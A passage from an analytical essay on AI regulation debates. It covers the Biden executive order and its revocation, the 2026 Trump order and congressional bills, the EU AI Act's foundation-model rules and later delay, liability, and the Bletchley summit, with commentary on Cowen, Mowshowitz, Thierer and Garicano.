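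The order's text gives Thierer more support than Mowshowitz acknowledged. Section 4.3 required the Department of Homeland Security to include NIST's framework in safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, within 180 days. The president's national security adviser and budget director then had another 240 days to coordinate agencies' work to "take steps for the Federal Government to mandate such guidelines", or parts of them. The order thus set a timetable for making voluntary guidance compulsory, as Thierer predicted. Mowshowitz's summary of the section describes reports on cybersecurity but omits the mandate.

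Mowshowitz also said openly that he wanted more than reports. He wrote that the order was partly groundwork for regulating computing power, and that limits on it were the only proposal he knew of that could plausibly hold back dangerous systems until they were safe. A reader of his post thought the order's vocabulary mattered more than its demands, because once official documents define "model weights" and "compute thresholds", the next rule is easier to write, just as a fire code for restaurants is easier to pass where the law already defines a restaurant. Thierer and Mowshowitz therefore expected much the same path from reports to restrictions, so the small first step would not reassure Thierer. They disagreed mainly over whether AI is dangerous enough to justify the restrictions.

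### From revocation to the bills of December 2026

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Transformer, *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable*). It had lasted less than 15 months. If every agency had met its deadline, the steps towards mandatory guidelines for infrastructure would have been due around 23 December 2024, four weeks before the revocation. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), a later Trump order, calls Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

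The revocation counts against the simple form of the ratchet argument, since a new president undid the order by signing a new one. Cowen was right that the critics had overrated the order's force. But he doubted its legality and enforcement, and the order ended because the other party won an election.

The threshold had hardly mattered by then. Meta's largest model of 2024, Llama 3.1, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 3.7 × 10^25 operations, little more than a third of the threshold. Companies seldom publish such figures, so another model may have used more. The model most likely to have crossed the threshold while the order was in force is Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which finished its main training run in early January 2025 and was released that February. The reporting duty also covered planned training,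 so companies could owe the government information before any model had crossed the threshold.

The Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's order, issued its own on 2 June 2026. The new order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. The National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities instead of a compute threshold. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August as the deadline for defining the models covered.

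Section 3(c) says that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the same section still creates what a mandatory system would need, because it will give the government a test that shows when a model has become dangerous. Mowshowitz went further and called the scheme a licensing requirement in practice, since no leading company would dare refuse the president. He still preferred it to no scheme. In 2023 he had told opponents of the Biden order to judge it by its words, but he was now discounting an order's wording himself, much as Thierer had.

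Transformer attributes the reversal to the models' abilities, saying that Anthropic's Mythos was so good at finding software weaknesses that the government could no longer treat the risk as imaginary. This fits the dates better than the ratchet argument, because the White House had spent more than a year moving away from regulation. The ratchet argument blames the growth of rules on officials and their paperwork, but here a new danger changed the minds of people who had promised to deregulate.

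Congress had passed no general law for frontier models by 4 December 2026, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, the licensing that Biden's order left out. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, which had Republican sponsors, was meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but the new version leaves stronger state laws in place.

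The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to outsiders. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities, though most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months. Mowshowitz's *AI #36: In the Background* (2023) records that in the week of Biden's order, the Commerce Department was setting up the center, then called the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate the most advanced models. Trump's administration revoked the order but kept the institute and renamed it. An office that began by evaluating models could now gain the power to hold back their development, which supports the ratchet argument and is the kind of growth Thierer had warned about.

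## European rules and international agreements: the EU AI Act and the Bletchley summit

By the autumn of 2023 the European Union was close to adopting a general law that imposes duties on AI companies before their products reach the market. Cowen wanted Congress to put off such a law. His known comment on the EU negotiations is a few words in a links post of 11 November, when the European law seemed to be in trouble.

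### The dispute over foundation models

The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems into four tiers by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour. It allowed high-risk uses, including hiring, education and medical devices, if the company met a long list of requirements. Basic chatbots fell into a limited-risk tier, where the main requirement was to tell people they were talking to a machine. The draft imposed almost no requirements on spam filters and most other software.

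A model like GPT-4, which can write a poem or screen job applicants, did not fit this scheme. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, negotiators therefore discussed duties for general models themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* describes one proposal, under which a provider that licensed its system to other companies for risky purposes would have to give them the information they needed to comply with the law.

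On 9 November, officials in a technical committee of the Council, which represents the member governments, objected to any regulation of foundation models. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that he would have put the law's chances at 10 per cent at most when he left the room. France and Germany argued that the proposed rules would hurt European companies such as Mistral, a French start-up that builds language models. Italy joined them in a paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation", according to a Euractiv report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Under their proposal, developers would have followed codes of conduct, at first with no penalties for breaking them.

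Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, compared a foundation model to an engine or a programming language. In a statement that Willison quotes, he pointed out that governments ban malware but do not regulate the C language, even though someone could write malware in it. One weakness of the comparison is that a capable model, unlike C, can write much of the malware for a person who can't program.

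Exempting the models would also have moved the burden from developers such as Mistral to the smaller companies that build on their models. A five-person firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model has to show that the tool meets the high-risk requirements, but only the model's developer can inspect the training data or retrain the model.

The negotiators settled the question in the first week of December. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports that they had provisional terms by early Thursday, the 7th, and that police use of AI then held up the talks. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to publish a summary of its training material. The Commission would list the models that posed a "systemic risk", and their developers would also have to test them for dangers, report serious incidents and protect them against theft.

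The law presumes such a risk when a model takes more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. Mistral's main model at the time had about 7.3 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, it would have reached the European threshold only after training on roughly 230 trillion tokens (10^25 ÷ (6 × 7.3 × 10^9)), some 15 times as much text as Meta later used for Llama 3.1. France and Germany failed to get foundation models excluded from the law, but the compromise spared Mistral, the company they had been defending, from the heavier duties.

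### "Good for them"

Two days after the meeting ended, Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution that the EU "seems to be slowing down with its anti-AI regulations", linked to two reports and added "Good for them." He gave no reason. At about the same time he posted part of a Bloomberg column arguing that Americans should worry about Europe's relative economic decline, not gloat over it. He wrote that the United States needs a Europe that can contain its populist right, manage migration and help defend Ukraine, and he doubted that a declining Europe could do these things well. He wished it would pursue growth more urgently.

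The two posts together suggest that his praise was sincere, and that he wanted Europe to prosper and thought the rules would get in the way. This connection between the posts is an inference, because the part of the column he posted does not mention AI. "Anti-AI" is his own label for a law that allows most uses of the technology.

The slowdown he welcomed affected only the rules for foundation models. The French and German position, that governments should regulate the uses of AI and not the models themselves, was close to his own modular regulation. But it would have kept the high-risk tier, which requires a company to show that its product complies before selling it. He had objected to much the same burden of proof when he argued against licensing, so adopting the French and German position would have given him only part of what he wanted.

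### Rules before harm or liability after it

Instead of checking products in advance, regulators can let companies sell them and make the companies pay for any damage. Verfassungsblog's *Europe and the Global Race to Regulate AI* (2023), published the day after the walk-out, favours this approach for a reason Cowen shared. Legislators are unlikely to foresee how people will use a general-purpose technology, so a list of risky uses will contain mistakes. Liability requires no such list and gives the company, which knows its product best, a reason to look for dangers. On 4 December Cowen linked on Marginal Revolution to a model of optimal liability for AI. He found it "amazing how the economists suddenly are cleaning up in this field", but did not endorse the model's argument.

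Liability works well when victims know who harmed them. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants and each loses €5,000, for a total of €5 million. Most of them will never learn that the program made a mistake. If only 20 sue and win, the company pays €100,000, so it would lose money by spending €200,000 on a repair, even though the repair would prevent the whole €5 million of harm. The Act's requirements for automatic records and human oversight address this problem. The records would also help applicants who did sue, so rules set in advance can make liability work better.

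The EU has since moved away from the economists' advice. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which was meant to make such lawsuits easier. A revised Product Liability Directive covers software sold after 9 December 2026, but it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help the rejected applicant.

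### Garicano's critique and the burden on small firms

Pieter Garicano published a much fuller attack on the Act in the newsletter Silicon Continent in 2024. In the same post, he announced a grant from Emergent Ventures, which Cowen runs, to work on the newsletter full time. The grant shows that Cowen thought the project worth supporting, but the arguments are Garicano's.

Garicano's main example is a start-up that has built an AI tutor. Because education is a high-risk use, the company must set up systems for managing risk and quality, write technical documentation, log the tutor's activity, build in a stop button and keep its paperwork for ten years. He also lists an outside certificate, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, an authorised representative in the EU and fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of revenue, whichever is higher.

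The second half of that list is mostly wrong for his example. Under Article 43, the maker of an AI tutor checks its own compliance, without an outside body. Certain users, such as a state school, must carry out the rights assessment, and only companies based outside the EU need a representative. For small firms, Article 99 sets the maximum fine at the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with revenue of €2 million risks a fine of up to €60,000.

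His economic point still holds after these corrections. Compliance is largely a fixed cost, and he compares it to making everyone who bakes cookies buy a $1 million machine, which Google can afford and a local bakery can't. If the paperwork for the tutor cost €300,000, it would take 15 per cent of the start-up's revenue but only 0.0003 per cent for a company with revenue of €100 billion, so the large company might welcome the rule.

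Garicano also expects uneven enforcement. Each of the 27 countries needs at least one authority to supervise the market and another to oversee the bodies that certify products. With the EU's own AI Office, that makes at least 55 organisations, all of which must find staff who understand AI. The law was meant to give Europe a single set of rules, but a company selling in ten countries may face a different interpretation in each.

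He thinks the underlying mistake was to treat a general technology like a product, as if a 19th-century government had declared electrical appliances high-risk before anyone had invented the dishwasher. The Act places few demands on AI that tidies up text and strict ones on AI that makes decisions about people. He expects the largest gains from the second kind, but its mistakes also do the most damage. One of his readers replied that an AI should pass some safety tests before it teaches children, even if this costs the companies money.

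Garicano admitted that the AI Act could not yet be the reason American companies were withholding products from Europe. Most of the Act did not yet apply, and Meta blamed data protection law, while Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law.

### The Act in 2026

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans took effect the following February. Garicano wanted the EU to start over before the high-risk rules took effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them instead. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters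 into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for hiring, education, credit and similar uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices start in 2028.

Legislators' official reason for the delay, according to Agence Europe, was that the duties should wait until the technical standards were available. Companies had also complained that overlapping rules made it hard to compete with American and Asian rivals. AIhub's *EU proposal to delay parts of its AI Act* (2025) argued that the delay put large technology companies ahead of fairness. Critics of the Act were also dissatisfied. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive and Brussels has only postponed them. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes an interview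 in which Gabriele Mazzini, the main author of the original draft, blamed "alarmism and time pressure" for bad lawmaking.

Other parts of the law have become stricter. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* explains that the AI Omnibus added bans, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, including by issuing fines and ordering a model off the market. The rules that France and Germany tried to remove in November 2023 are thus in force before the rules for high-risk uses, which they had been willing to keep.

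### Bletchley and the talks with China

The Bletchley summit produced no binding rules. The governments declared that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to cooperate on research into the risks. The Center for AI Safety lists two practical results: Britain announced an international panel of experts, modelled on the UN's climate panel, to summarise the science, and eight AI companies agreed to let several governments test their models, in some cases before release.

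In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin thought the summit had moved the world forward on AI safety, while the Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* dismissed the results as "commonplace platitudes". Martin's view has held up better for the scientific work, since the panel published its first full report in January 2025 and Britain's new safety institute went on testing models. The political agreement was weaker. Governments met again in Seoul in 2024 and in Paris in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", AIhub reports. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration.

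Cowen left almost no record of his views on the Bletchley summit. He mentions it in his October column only as part of a flurry of policy activity, and does not indicate whether he approved of it. The closest thing to a comment on British policy is a short Marginal Revolution post from two weeks after the summit, probably by Cowen. The post, titled "England is underrated, a continuing series", quotes a Financial Times report that Britain would pass no AI law "in the short term" because the government feared that heavy-handed rules would hold back the industry. It also links to news that Britain had become the first country to approve a therapy based on Crispr gene editing. The writer was praising Britain for holding off on AI legislation and approving a medicine quickly, and did not mention the summit.

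On 13 November Cowen linked on Marginal Revolution to a piece with the words "On the Biden-Xi AI agreement?" The two presidents were to meet in California two days later, and newspapers had reported that they might promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. Cowen may have added the question mark because he doubted such a promise, or only because nobody had confirmed the news. *AI #38*, one of Mowshowitz's weekly surveys, reported that "Biden and Xi make a deal", but the meeting produced only an agreement to hold talks about AI's risks. A year later they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

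The following week, Cowen posted part of a column on existential risk on Marginal Revolution. He thought AI was more likely to lower the total risk to humanity than to raise it, because better science would help against the other dangers. He listed the risk that China or another hostile power might build super-powerful AI before the United States, which he called "not quite existential but worth avoiding". That risk is a reason to reject an agreement that slows only the United States, but not a reason to reject one that binds both countries and that each can verify.
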